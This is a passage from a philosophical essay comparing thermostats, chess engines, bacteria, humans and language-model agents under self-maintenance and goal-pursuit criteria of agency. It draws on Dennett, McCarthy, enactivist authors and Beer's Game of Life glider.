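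The switching rule predicts all this. Someone who wanted the room at 20 degrees would soon learn to leave the cooler off in winter. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that the thermostat isn't an agent, but that the thermostat and the process that created it together are one, because designers who knew about the cooler would have built the thermostat differently. This seems right about the combined system, though only the designers adapt.

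### Why anyone would say that a thermostat has beliefs

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought that even a thermostat could have beliefs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. He thought thermostats were a good place to work out a theory of belief because we know how they work, but that ascribing beliefs was most useful for things whose structure we know very incompletely.

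Most of McCarthy's reasons for ascribing beliefs to machines concern complicated programs. Someone with a program's complete text may still be unable to tell what state it is in, and simulating it may be far too slow. Ascribing beliefs also helps with repairs, since an engineer can often diagnose a fault as a false belief and then look for its cause. This applies to the thermostat in a small way. If the room is always cold, it may help to say that the thermostat believes the room is warmer than it is, perhaps because somebody put it above a radiator.

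McCarthy ascribed mental qualities one at a time and declined to answer objections of the form "unless it also does X, it has no mental qualities". He also suggested counting a machine's output as deliberate if different intentions would have changed it. If we treat the dial setting as an intention, the thermostat passes this test, because in an 18-degree room it will heat with the dial at 20 but not at 15. It fails Kenton and colleagues' test, which keeps the goal fixed and varies the effects of the thermostat's actions, because it doesn't respond to a new kind of heater.

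Dennett is less enthusiastic about granting beliefs to the thermostat, which he calls about as "degenerate" a case of an intentional system as could hold our attention for more than a moment. We might say it has half a dozen beliefs, for example that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. But it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same control unit could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states are about the boiler only because somebody attached it to one.

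Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat by giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also chooses its own fuel, buys from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition makes it harder to find another job the device could do without changes to its internal organisation. Eventually we can say that it has beliefs about heat and about the room it heats, because we can't think of anywhere else it would work. Dennett includes the simple thermostat to show where this progression starts.

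### Authors who refuse

Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher who describes himself as being in Dennett's camp, thinks Dennett should have excluded the thermostat. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), he argues that we are entitled to explain behaviour by beliefs and wants only if they unify episodes that otherwise have nothing in common, which he calls the "unity condition". Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, so saying that the creature wants food adds nothing to the explanation. A fox may dig, wait, chase or steal in response to many different sights and smells. Its hunting episodes share the fact that in each one the fox can do something that will probably get it food.

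The thermostat fails Bennett's condition because "it's below 19.5 degrees" already covers every occasion on which it turns on. He adds that being an artefact is irrelevant. A machine with varied enough behaviour would pass, and a simple enough animal would fail.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, deny that a thermostat is an agent because it merely reacts and has no internal means of evaluating alternatives. They think it's circular to judge agency by behaviour alone, because behaviour can mislead us about the mechanism behind it. They sort systems into three classes. A Class I system maps its input directly to its output and has no memory. A Class II system has memory but processes information by fixed rules. In a Class III system, the rules themselves change through the system's own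 activity. They hold that a system must be in Class III to be an agent, but that this isn't sufficient.

The classes are harder to apply than they look. Kagan and colleagues give on/off thermostats as an example of Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats as an example of Class II, but "bang-bang" is an engineer's name for on/off control. A thermostat with a gap between its two switching temperatures has a little memory, because within that gap it is on if the room has been warming up and off if the room has been cooling down. Their definitions seem to put it in Class II, but it isn't a candidate for agency whichever class it belongs to.

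Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) use a stricter version of the goal-pursuit criterion in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*. They require an agent to model the world, use the model to work out the likely consequences of different actions, and reliably perform the action with the highest expected utility. They set aside Russell and Norvig's "simple reflex agents", such as thermostats, which follow fixed rules linking conditions to actions. They also set aside biological accounts that equate agency with self-maintenance. They don't claim that these uses of the word are wrong, only that they are interested in the kind of agency people exercise when they deliberate.

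### The bacterium has the same problem

These reasons for rejecting the thermostat also count against *E. coli*. A biologist can predict its swimming from the rule that it tumbles less often when the concentration of an attractant is rising. Assuming that it wants food gives no better predictions, and worse ones when the cell can't use the attractant. Like Bennett's sea creature, the cell responds to one kind of stimulus with one kind of change in movement. It doesn't compare imagined courses of action, so Adlam and colleagues would exclude it along with the thermostat.

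*E. coli* is harder to place in Kagan and colleagues' classes. It gradually stops responding to a steady concentration, so its past affects how it responds now. The cell is in Class II if we treat its sensitivity as part of its state and the state changes by a fixed rule, but in Class III if we treat its sensitivity as one of the rules. Barandiaran and colleagues had the same difficulty deciding which features of a dive belonged to the diver's state and which were conditions on it.

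Bacteria that swim only towards chemicals they can metabolise are a better case of goal pursuit than thermostats, because "it goes towards what it can feed on" describes their behaviour across several chemicals and situations, which no single stimulus does. But a somewhat longer rule that mentions the state of the metabolism would describe it just as well. Such a cell is the standard example of an agent on the self-maintenance criterion, but at best a slightly better example than the thermostat on the goal-pursuit criterion.

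### The chess engine

Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) introduced the intentional stance with a chess-playing computer. Someone who wants to predict its moves could in principle trace the electricity through the circuits or follow the program by hand, but the best programs were already too complicated for even their designers to do this. Her best hope is to work out which move would be most rational given the rules and the goal of winning, and assume that the computer will make it. Dennett adds that she can refuse to think of the computer this way and "accept its checkmates".

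In 1971, Dennett said our predictions would be the same whether we called the computer's states beliefs, "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots", and he didn't claim that it really had beliefs. He also called its rationality "pinched and artificial", because no person or animal is only a chess player. Ten years later, he claimed that anything we can reliably predict in this way is a believer in the fullest sense.

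The engine gives the goal-pursuit view much stronger support than the thermostat does. Suppose a typical position has thirty legal moves, six of them reasonable, which is about Dennett's own estimate. An observer who thinks the engine is trying to win might be 90% sure that it will choose one of the six, so she gives each a probability of 0.15. Someone with no idea what it is doing gives every legal move a probability of one in thirty. If the engine always chooses one of the six, the first observer gives each chosen move 4.5 times the probability that the second does, and over a forty-move game she gives the whole sequence more than 10²⁶ times the probability.

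The engine's own program is a rule too, and if the engine always plays the same move in the same position, the program predicts every move with probability 1. Compared with giving each move a probability of 0.15, that is a gain of about 2.7 bits per move. But suppose the program takes ten million bits to write down, which is modest for a modern engine, and each bit halves its prior probability. If the goal's description doesn't have to include the planning, as in Orseau and colleagues' basic method, the program becomes more probable than the goal only after about 3.7 million moves, or some 90,000 games.

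Anyone with a second copy of the engine could also find out its next move by running the copy, which can't be done with a person. But ascribing a goal to the engine is still useful. McCarthy ascribed beliefs partly because they support general statements that no finite number of simulations would establish. Running the copy on one position, for example, doesn't tell us that the engine will avoid giving away its queen in positions nobody has tried.

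Modern engines have made Dennett's advice harder to follow. He warned that someone worse than the computer at finding the best move might not be able to predict what it would play. People are now far weaker than Stockfish, so they often can't predict its individual moves. But by assuming that it is trying to win, they can predict that they will lose.

### Changing the rules of chess

Kenton and colleagues would ask whether the engine changes its play when its moves have different effects. Within a game it does. If an opponent blocks one line of attack, the engine searches for another. But if the rules changed so that bishops moved like knights, an engine that nobody had updated would keep searching under the old rules and propose illegal moves.

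If a programmer edits the engine's list of legal moves so that bishops can move like knights, the search works as before, and the engine immediately starts using its bishops to fork pieces as a knight can. Its evaluations may be worse, because it learned them from ordinary chess. The programmer can't make the same change to a network that has learned to propose moves without searching, because it has no list of moves to edit.

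The verdict therefore depends on whether the programmer has informed the engine or redesigned it. Kenton and colleagues say that we can easily inform a person, for example by telling her something. Editing a list of moves seems closer to this than rewiring a thermostat, because one small change alters how the engine plays in almost every position, in ways that suit the goal of winning. If the programmer had to correct the play in each position separately, the work would be closer to redesign.

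The engine does well on Adlam and colleagues' requirements. It represents the board, tries moves on that representation and chooses the one that leads to the best result. Adlam and colleagues say a model of the world should include the agent's own place in it. The engine represents which side it is playing and whose turn it is, which is probably all the self-knowledge it needs for chess, but it doesn't represent that it is a program running on a computer.

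### What the engine has to lose

Enactivists object that nothing is at stake for a chess engine. It can lose a hundred games in a row and start the next one just as strong. It also doesn't mark itself off from its surroundings. If a thousand computers run copies of the program, the engine itself doesn't determine whether there is one engine or a thousand. Barandiaran and colleagues say that an agent's identity must be at risk in some way in any action, and the engine's isn't.

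The chess engine's norm is also derived. If a programmer put a minus sign in front of its evaluation function, the engine would play to lose, but it would search just as quickly and run for just as long. A bacterium altered to swim away from everything it could eat would starve. Reversing a norm is a good test of where it comes from, because a system can survive the reversal of a derived norm but not of one that its own continuation depends on.

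People who hold the goal-pursuit view can accept all this. A woman playing a friendly game has nothing important at stake, but she is still trying to win, and her opponent would be wrong to assume otherwise. Enactivists can reply that she can take an interest in a game because she already has concerns of her own, whereas the engine has none. This may be true, but it explains why the game matters to her, not what makes it true that she is trying to win.

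### The verdicts

The table applies the conditions to all four systems. The first three rows belong to the self-maintenance criterion, and the next four to different versions of the goal-pursuit criterion.

| Condition | Thermostat | Chess engine | *E. coli* | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks itself off from its surroundings | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is the source of the interaction | In a borrowed sense | In a borrowed sense | Yes | Yes |
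| Acts on a norm of its own | No, the owner sets it | No, the programmers set it | Yes, but doubtful when it swims towards things it can't use | Yes |
| A goal predicts it better than a short rule | No, a tie | Yes, by a huge margin | No, at best a tie | Yes |
| Adapts if its actions have new effects | No | Only if someone updates its rules | Not by itself | Yes |
| Compares the modelled outcomes of its options | No | Yes | No | Yes |
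| Has coherent preferences | Trivially | Yes, by design | Trivially, if at all | Often not |
| Agent by self-maintenance? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agent by goal pursuit? | Barely or not at all | On most tests | Barely or not at all | Yes |

Most tests for goal pursuit exclude the thermostat or make its status depend on the observer's prior, so only generous views such as McCarthy's conflict with enactivism on this case. The chess engine and the bacterium get nearly opposite results. The coherence row helps little, because the thermostat passes and people often fail by choosing inconsistently between gambles.

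### A thermostat that warms its own battery

Whether a machine counts as an agent may depend on a feature that an engineer could change. Suppose a thermostat's switch runs on a battery that stops working below 5 degrees. The switch keeps the heater running, and the heater warms and recharges the battery. If the battery, switch or heater stops working, the others soon stop too.

This seems to satisfy the 2009 definition. There is now a network of processes that depend on one another and would run down in isolation. The battery's chemistry sets the network's viability condition at 5 degrees. By turning on the heater, the thermostat changes its interaction with the room in a way that helps maintain the network.

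But the thermostat's own norm is to stay above 5 degrees, while the 20 degrees on the dial is still the owner's norm. If the owner turns the dial to 3, the thermostat will let the room get colder until its battery fails, so heating the room keeps the thermostat running only by coincidence. On the stricter reading in Barandiaran and colleagues' footnote, which doesn't count regulation by a fixed rule, the thermostat still isn't an agent.

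If the engineer makes the set point rise whenever the battery weakens, the thermostat detects that it is approaching a limit and responds before reaching it, as Di Paolo's adaptivity requires. Barandiaran and colleagues then seem to have little left to object to. They could point out that the thermostat's box and wires last without any help, but their definition covers processes rather than materials. They could also say that a new battery would revive it after ten years, but some bacteria can revive after years in a freezer too.

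Those who think agency needs a metabolism would still deny that the thermostat is an agent, because it can't make a switch or a battery. The verdict under the goal-pursuit criterion hardly changes. With the dial at 20, the original and the first modified thermostat behave identically, so watching them wouldn't tell them apart. The second modified thermostat needs only a slightly longer rule.

### An engine that someone deletes when it loses

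Suppose instead that a tournament host deletes any engine that loses a game. An engine in this tournament still fails the self-maintenance criterion, even though it may now seem to have a stake in winning. The program doesn't need other processes to keep it from running down, and it would last indefinitely if the host left it alone. The threat comes entirely from the host, who could just as easily delete the winners, in which case the same play that had kept the engine in existence would get it deleted.

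The engine also does not pursue its own survival. Suppose it must choose between a safe move that guarantees a draw and a risky move that wins 60% of the time and loses otherwise. An engine that values a win at 1, a draw at 0.5 and a loss at 0 chooses the risky move, which is worth 0.6, over the safe one, which is worth 0.5. An engine that valued only its survival would value a draw as highly as a win, because the host does not delete it in either case. It would choose the safe move, worth 1, over the risky one, worth 0.6. An observer can therefore tell from the engine's choices in such positions that the threat of deletion has not changed its goal.

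If the programmers changed the values so that the engine played for draws, it would pursue its survival as a goal, but its processes still wouldn't sustain one another. A program that had to earn money for its own electricity would come closer to maintaining itself, because its activity would supply something it needed to continue.

### Whether natural selection is our designer

If the host starts with a thousand slightly different engines and repeatedly replaces the losers with slightly altered copies of the winners, the survivors will play well after many rounds, although nobody has told them how. Natural selection shaped bacteria and people in a broadly similar way, which raises the question of why the engine's norm should be derived and ours not.

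Dennett (1994) presses this comparison in *Postscript, 1994*, where he defends his suggestion that we are, in Richard Dawkins's phrase, survival machines for our genes. On this view, a design process produced our bodies, as one produced the thermostat, though ours was slower. Bennett reports that, for Dennett, we can say what a machine wants only with the help of facts about what its owners want it for, and likewise what an animal wants only with the help of facts about what evolution selected its features for. If a norm is derived whenever it has an outside source, then all our norms are derived.

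Enactivists can answer that the origin of a norm doesn't matter. For Barandiaran and colleagues, a norm belongs to a system if it follows from the system's present organisation. Suppose a bacterium came together by accident, identical to a living one in every molecule. It would have no evolutionary history, but it would still starve without sugar. The thermostat's set point is derived, whoever chose it, because nothing about the thermostat depends on the room being at 20 degrees.

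I think this reply succeeds against the claim that natural selection makes all norms derived. But it means that enactivists can't dismiss a machine because somebody designed it. If chemists built a cell that kept itself going, its norms would be its own, even if they had built it to make insulin. For the same reason, the thermostat with the weakening battery is a harder case for enactivists.

Some people on the goal-pursuit side also think origin is irrelevant. Bennett points out that people explained one another's behaviour by beliefs and wants for centuries before anyone had thought of evolution. He thinks what matters is how an animal behaves, and would behave, in various environments. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira 2026), a theoretical paper from an AI company, counts an agent as autonomous even if its goals came from outside, provided nobody still has the authority to direct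 it on their behalf. It therefore classifies a program that learns a game by playing against itself as autonomous.

The appeal to present organisation has trouble with behaviour that natural selection explains but self-maintenance doesn't. Pacific salmon swim upstream to spawn and then die. A salmon that never reaches the spawning ground seems to have failed at something, but reaching it does nothing to keep the salmon alive. Enactivists could say that the norm comes from the lineage, which maintains itself through spawning. But then the norm would belong to the lineage and not to the fish, much as the thermostat's norm belongs to its owner.

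Enactivists have similar trouble explaining mistakes. They could call *E. coli*'s swim towards a useless chemical a mistake because swimming usually helps the cell, but a cell that has spent its whole life in a laboratory dish full of that chemical has never gained anything by swimming. The obvious explanation for why it is still making a mistake is that swimming helped its ancestors.

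## Whether norms belong to the system or to the observer

On the self-maintenance view, the thermostat that warms its own battery seems to have its own norm of staying above 5 degrees, the temperature at which the battery fails. This is right only if the limit exists regardless of what anyone thinks about the thermostat, and if such a limit amounts to a norm. Critics have challenged both claims.

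### Choices that come before a verdict

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues argue that judging whether a system is an agent requires choices that the system doesn't settle. They call a full set of these choices a "reference frame". They start with four conditions for agency: the system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that each condition depends on such a choice.

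Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables a modeller includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge about their own method. The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or as part of her surroundings, depending on what she is doing with it. Similarly, a programmer can draw the boundary of a learning program that runs on a neural network around the whole network and its random-number generator, or around only the last few layers, and the best strategy for the program can change with the boundary.

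Someone has to choose which goals count, because every system that produces an output fits some goal. A rock, for example, might have the goal of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock. Abel and colleagues also cite a result about inferring rewards from behaviour: a reward that is always zero fits anything a system does, because no action could then be a mistake. Whether a system adapts likewise depends on what counts as a change. A program that always plays the same move in the same position adapts if any change in output counts, because it plays different moves in different positions, but not if only a change in its rule counts.

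Since a system needs all four properties to be an agent, Abel and colleagues conclude that agency is relative to a frame. They describe the argument as purely philosophical, and leave a formal definition of a frame and a proof to later work. They have shown that people who choose different frames can reach different verdicts about whether a system is an agent. They also make the stronger claim that the choices are arbitrary, but they ask how one should select a frame and suggest that predictive power might be the criterion. If one boundary gives much better predictions than another, choosing it is no more arbitrary than choosing the theory of the weather that predicts better.

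Abel and colleagues also changed one of the conditions they borrowed from Barandiaran and colleagues. Barandiaran and colleagues required the system to generate the norm that governs the interaction. Abel and colleagues require the system to have a goal, and they apply their argument to "input-output systems". Nobody can tell from inputs and outputs whether a system generates its own norm. Barandiaran and colleagues say we have to look inside the system, and they cite Marieke Rohde and John Stewart's argument that such claims are much less well supported when they are based on behaviour alone.

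Looking at a system's internal organisation settles some of the choices. The stick wouldn't run down if the person let go of it, so it isn't part of the network of processes that keeps her alive, however skilfully she uses it. The rock has no such network, so it doesn't matter that someone can invent a goal for it. The meaning of adaptation is also fixed, because a change counts only if it helps maintain some of the processes that make up the system. The argument about goals is therefore a good argument against inferring norms from behaviour, but not against norms that come from internal organisation.

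### What an observer still has to choose

The self-maintenance criterion still leaves some choices open. A physiologist can study one liver cell or the whole body, and each is a network of interdependent processes. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that several such networks can overlap in the same material, so more than one individual may meet the criterion in the same place. The physiologist also has to decide what counts as one process. McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer (2025), in *Matters of Life and Death in Computational Cell Biology*, ask how finely to divide processes and which of them are essential to a cell. Even the use of genes may not be essential, since some white blood cells expel their DNA as a net to trap microbes and stay active for a while without it.

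The result of a test can also depend on how long the scientist waits. Suppose she could switch off a person's bone marrow, which makes blood cells. Red blood cells last about four months, so nothing else in the body would stop within the hour. After an hour, she would conclude that the rest of the body doesn't depend on the marrow and leave it out of the network, but after a year she would include it.

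This kind of relativity does little harm. The observer chooses how long to wait but doesn't determine the outcome, and anyone else who waited a year would find the same thing. The speed of a train likewise depends on whether we measure it from the track or from another train, but the observer doesn't make the train move.

The choice of what to treat as a parameter and what to treat as a variable is more troublesome, because it can decide whether a description of a dive shows the diver as its source. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that this choice is often the modeller's. They suggest comparing the complexity of the mechanism that produces the behaviour with the complexity of the interaction, but they don't develop the idea. Abel and colleagues' argument does apply to this condition of the original definition.

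It is less plausible that observers choose the limits of a living thing. Biologists used to think that a cell was committed to dying once the outer membranes of its mitochondria, which supply most of its energy, became porous. McShaffrey and colleagues cite more recent work in which cells recovered if enough mitochondria survived to keep the metabolism going. The biologists had been wrong about where the limit was, and they couldn't have been wrong if observers chose it.

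In computer models, the modeller usually decides the limits of viability. One simulation of *E. coli* colonies treated a cell as dead when a hole in its wall passed a critical size. McShaffrey and colleagues call this "extrinsic" viability, in contrast to the "intrinsic" limits of a real cell, which depend on whether the processes that regenerate it can continue.

### The same problem with goals

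*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, by Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard, argues similarly against objective facts about goals. A mouse runs through a maze towards some cheese. It may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything that will relieve its hunger, and it may want to eat now or save the cheese for later. All these goals fit the run equally well. An experimenter can separate two of them by changing the cheese, but there is always a finer distinction that she hasn't tested.

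A second mouse makes the best move harder to calculate, because it then depends on what the other mouse is likely to do. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The number of possible strategies grows so quickly that calculating what an ideal mouse would do soon becomes impractical.

Rajcic and Søgaard also tested whether a goal can be read from a system's insides. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks to separate two clouds of points, each on one of two versions of the task. They then trained other programs to identify which version a network had learned from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). These particular programs did no better than guessing. The result is weak evidence about goals in general, because a network that only sorts points is hardly pursuing anything, and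 someone with sample points from each version could probably identify the task by running the network.

A cell's needs are easier to specify than a mouse's goals. A bacterium's chemistry determines which molecules can feed its metabolism, so nobody has to decide whether it needs this sugar molecule or sugar in general. The cell's needs therefore don't depend on how we describe them, but this doesn't show that the cell has norms, which the self-maintenance criterion requires.

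### A glider's limits

The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life lets researchers study needs in a world whose laws they know completely. It is a cellular automaton whose cells are each on or off. At each step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off comes on if exactly three are. All other cells turn off or stay off. A small pattern called a glider recovers its shape every four steps, one square further along a diagonal.

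Randall Beer treated the glider as a self-producing system in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*. The glider's on cells can keep the pattern going only if the cells around them are off, so he counted those off cells as part of the glider, a kind of membrane. Just outside them are 24 more cells, which have 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible on-off combinations. He tried every combination on each of the glider's two basic shapes. Of these, 99.57% destroyed one shape and 99.87% destroyed the other. In the remaining cases a glider survived, though sometimes it faced a different way.

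In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul later worked out these limits from the glider's organisation. They defined a process as a rule that takes a three-by-three patch of cells and gives the next state of the middle cell. Then they traced which processes supply the conditions for which others, and found a network of 352 processes and 5,912 links. Thirty-two of the processes supported no others and produced only "waste" that the glider leaves behind.

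Beer and colleagues gave the network to an algorithm that fitted the processes together in space. It produced sixteen arrangements, one for each form and orientation of the glider. They recovered from these exactly the pattern of survivable changes found in the exhaustive trials. They then considered a block of 78 cells, enough to hold a glider and two layers of surroundings. About 144 quadrillion states of this block have a glider at the centre, and the glider survives the next step in about 183 trillion of them, or roughly one in 790.

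The modellers set the threshold at which the simulated *E. coli* dies, but the limit at which the glider dies follows from the laws of the grid and the network of processes. This is the nearest anyone has come to the test that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed, in which someone applies the definition to a set of equations without knowing what they represent.

It still falls short of that test, because Beer began with a pattern that he already recognised. He defined a glider as a three-by-three pattern that repeats every four steps, shifted one square diagonally, and found that 16 of the 512 possible patterns qualified. He also had to decide what counts as the same individual. He treats a glider that turns round as surviving, but one that collapses into a block, a motionless square of four on cells, as dead. According to *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life*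 (2020), Beer found that blocks also have a closed network and a boundary, the two conditions for autopoiesis. So there would be a self-producing system both before and after the collapse. Beer can answer that the two have different networks, which is a good reason to count the collapse as death, but he has to supply that reason himself.

Gaul has extended the method to a larger family of cellular automata and to one in continuous space. Other researchers search for self-maintaining patterns instead of starting with a known one. Gautier Hamon and colleagues used machine learning to look for versions of Lenia, a continuous relative of the Game of Life, in which patterns hold together while moving among obstacles. The patterns do this by following the rules of their world, with no separate controller. But the researchers decided in advance to look for patterns that move and stay whole. McShaffrey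 and colleagues think we are still very far from deriving the limits of a real cell the way Beer derived the glider's.

### From "it would perish" to "it ought"

The glider is also a good test of the step from needs to norms. We know exactly which cells would destroy it if they came on, but hardly anyone would conclude that those cells ought to stay off, or that the glider has done something wrong when it runs into them.

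Barandiaran and colleagues take this step for organisms when they say that there is something an organism ought to do, "not for an external observer but for itself". David Hume complained in the eighteenth century that writers slide from what is the case to what ought to be the case without explaining how. The argument about organisms seems to do the same:

1. The cell will perish unless it takes in sugar.
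2. So the cell ought to take in sugar.

The second statement follows only if the cell ought to go on existing, or if going on existing is good for it. Otherwise we could also argue that a candle flame ought to take in oxygen, since it will go out if it doesn't. Jonas supplied the missing premise when he said that "to be" is the intrinsic goal of a living thing. But his opponents deny this, so he can't use it to persuade them.

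Enactivists might use "ought" only to refer to a standard that a thing can meet or miss. We say that a heart ought to pump blood, and that a heart that doesn't is failing, without implying that anyone should care. This avoids Hume's complaint but doesn't explain why the standard is continuing rather than perishing. The best answer is that an organism's processes exist because they help to keep one another going, so we can explain their existence by their contribution to its survival but not by its eventual death.

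In apoptosis, a form of programmed death, a cell uses its own enzymes to digest itself and packages its remains so that they don't provoke an immune reaction. If a cell's norm is to keep itself going, then a cell that dies when signaled to has failed, and a cancer cell that doesn't respond to the signal has succeeded. Most biologists would say the reverse. Enactivists can reply that the norm comes from the body, which benefits when damaged cells die. That seems right, but the cell and the body are both self-maintaining networks, and the definition doesn't specify which of them sets the standard for the cell.

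### Circles and candle flames

Maturana avoided these problems by refusing to read purpose into autopoiesis, even after Varela changed his mind. Villalobos and Ward (2015) defend this position against the enactivists in *Living Systems*.

Enactivists say that living things determine their own behaviour while machines are controlled from outside. Maturana thought that the structure of every physical system, living or not, determines how it changes. Pressing a button on a washing machine starts it, but what happens next depends on the machine's structure. So self-determination in this sense doesn't distinguish a bacterium from a washing machine.

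Maturana did think that living things have a special circular organisation. An animal's movements affect what it senses, and what it senses affects how it moves, so the loop passes through its surroundings. We choose whether to describe the loop as starting with sensation or with movement. Maturana concluded that "the environment exists only for an observer". An animal considered simply as a closed loop has no inside or outside.

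Evan Thompson drew nearly the opposite conclusion in *Mind in Life* (2007), where he argued that this closed organisation gives an organism a point of view on a meaningful world. Villalobos and Ward object that a circle, unlike an arrow, has no direction, so it makes no sense to ask where it points. An organism may well be directed towards its surroundings, but the circular form of its activity can't be the reason.

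Thompson also relied on the fact that an organism interacts with only some features of its surroundings. For example, sucrose is food only because of the bacterium's metabolism. Villalobos and Ward reply that a candle flame also depends on oxygen and not on argon, but we don't say it values oxygen. If neither circularity nor selective interaction alone gives a thing a purpose, enactivists need to explain why the two together would. Villalobos and Ward don't claim that Maturana was right about living things, and they allow that enactivists might find some other justification.

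Their objection is strong against the argument they examine, but they explicitly leave out Di Paolo's idea of adaptivity. An adaptive cell works to reverse a drift towards its limits, so its activity has a direction that a circle lacks. A candle flame has no such response. The loop is also asymmetrical, because the cell can't last without sugar and water, but they will still be there if it dies.

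This reply explains how a system can be directed towards staying within its limits, but not why staying within them is good for the system. A thermostat that raises its set point when its battery weakens also responds to drift, but most enactivists would be reluctant to say that the battery's survival matters to the thermostat.

### Closure of constraints

Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, agrees that a network of precarious processes isn't enough for intentional agency, and proposes a stricter condition taken from the theoretical biologists Maël Montévil, Matteo Mossio and Alvaro Moreno. They distinguish processes from constraints, the structures that channel processes without being used up by them. A blood vessel constrains the flow of blood, and an enzyme constrains a reaction. A system has **closure of constraints** if its constraints depend on one another for their production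 or upkeep, as a cell's membrane and enzymes do.

Nave compares a bacterium with the control centre that keeps Britain's electricity grid at 400 kilovolts by forecasting demand and bringing in reserve power. The centre itself runs on electricity, so if it failed badly enough it would eventually shut itself down. But its transistors and copper wires would still be there, and it could start again when the power returned. If a bacterium's supply of energy and material stops, the enzymes and membrane that make its activity possible break down, so it has to stay active to continue existing.

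This gives enactivists a principled reason to exclude the thermostat that warms its own battery. Its heating keeps the battery working but doesn't produce the box, switch or heater that channel the process, and these would last without it. The condition also excludes a candle flame, which doesn't make its own wick. It makes habits harder to count as agents too, since the body produces and maintains most of the structures that channel them. Nave may be content with that result, since she is arguing for a difference between living systems and machines.

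Closure of constraints also addresses part of the problem about time. An enzyme is unchanged by a single reaction but wears out over a longer period, so it is a constraint on the timescale of the reaction and a product on the timescale of the cell's upkeep. The theory requires scientists to state these timescales, which the 2009 definition didn't mention.

Nave argues that only a system of this kind can truly have its own existence as the goal of its activity. She doesn't expect to convince people who think that only atoms exist, or those who think that only humans act. They could accept her whole account of how a bacterium rebuilds itself and still ask why stopping would be worse for the bacterium.

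## Language-model agents and software that pays for its own running

Nave's condition rules out every existing computer program, because none makes the transistors and wires it runs on. The three conditions of the 2009 definition (individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity) are less strict. Researchers have applied them to language models, and some have tried to write software that meets them.

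A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. In training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, first to make it predict text better and then to make it give answers that people rate highly. The weights normally stay fixed after training. A language-model agent is a large language model plus software that lets it use tools, keep notes and work through a task in many steps.

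### The three conditions applied to ChatGPT

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, find that ChatGPT fails the individuality and normativity conditions and partly fails the asymmetry condition. On individuality, they point out that people build the model and keep it running, and that its own activity neither helps produce it nor directly affects it. It is also hard to say whether the system would be the text being processed, the network itself, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes.

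On normativity, they argue that nothing ChatGPT does puts it at risk, and that its makers supplied the measure of error used in training. They add that it often can't recognise a failure by itself and carries on, though it may well find mistakes in its answer if someone asks it to look. They say its output still looks purposeful because it was trained on text that people wrote for their own purposes.

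Asymmetry is the hardest condition to decide. ChatGPT does nothing until a prompt arrives, and it keeps no trace of the exchange except the text. Barandiaran and Almendros compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to pursue his aims. But each word the model adds affects what it computes next. Engineers strengthen this effect when they give it a memory, tools, ways to plan and check its work, or other models to consult. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that these additions can partly overcome the model's reactive nature.

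They also accept that a different theory of mind would lead to a different conclusion. If having a mind means drawing inferences from representations of the world, they see little reason to deny that language models are agents. They themselves call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton", a sort of library that talks.

### Which of their premises have aged

Barandiaran and Almendros wrote that the model has no internal state, that it only reacts, and that agents built on it do badly at long tasks. They worried that small errors would accumulate with nobody there to correct them. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a 50-step task without an error only about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰).

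These premises describe current agents poorly. Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) say in *OpenLife* that coding agents that plan, use tools and carry out long tasks are already common. They also ran six agents of their own for about twelve weeks. These agents kept memories, woke up on a timer and often acted when nobody had sent them a message. The language model inside each agent kept nothing between sessions, but the agent's memories were stored in files outside the model, so "no internal state" is true only of the model.

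Whether an agent meets the asymmetry condition depends on these premises, and one that starts its own activity and changes its own later inputs comes close. The premises don't affect whether it meets the individuality and normativity conditions, because an agent that works for ten hours does no more to maintain its weights or hardware than a chatbot that answers one question.

Barandiaran and Almendros can't deny that a language-model agent has agency on the grounds that it has no metabolism, since they think a self-sustaining network of habits can also ground agency. The agent's notes may look like such a network, because they shape its behaviour and its behaviour changes them. But the notes aren't precarious like habits, which fade unless someone repeats them, because a file stays the same on a disk even when nothing uses it.

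Their point about unnoticed mistakes isn't strong evidence. They acknowledge that newer "reasoning" models often have planning and self-checking built in, and a bacterium that swims towards a chemical it can't use doesn't notice its mistake either.

### Jaeger's three differences

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) extends the denial of agency to every algorithm that runs on an ordinary computer, citing three differences between algorithms and organisms.

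Organisms make themselves, and nobody gave them their primary goal, which is to go on existing. An algorithm gets its goals, however indirectly, from a programmer or from whoever chose its training. Jaeger also points out that we can store an algorithm, erase it and reload it without affecting how it performs, so it can't spend energy on persisting.

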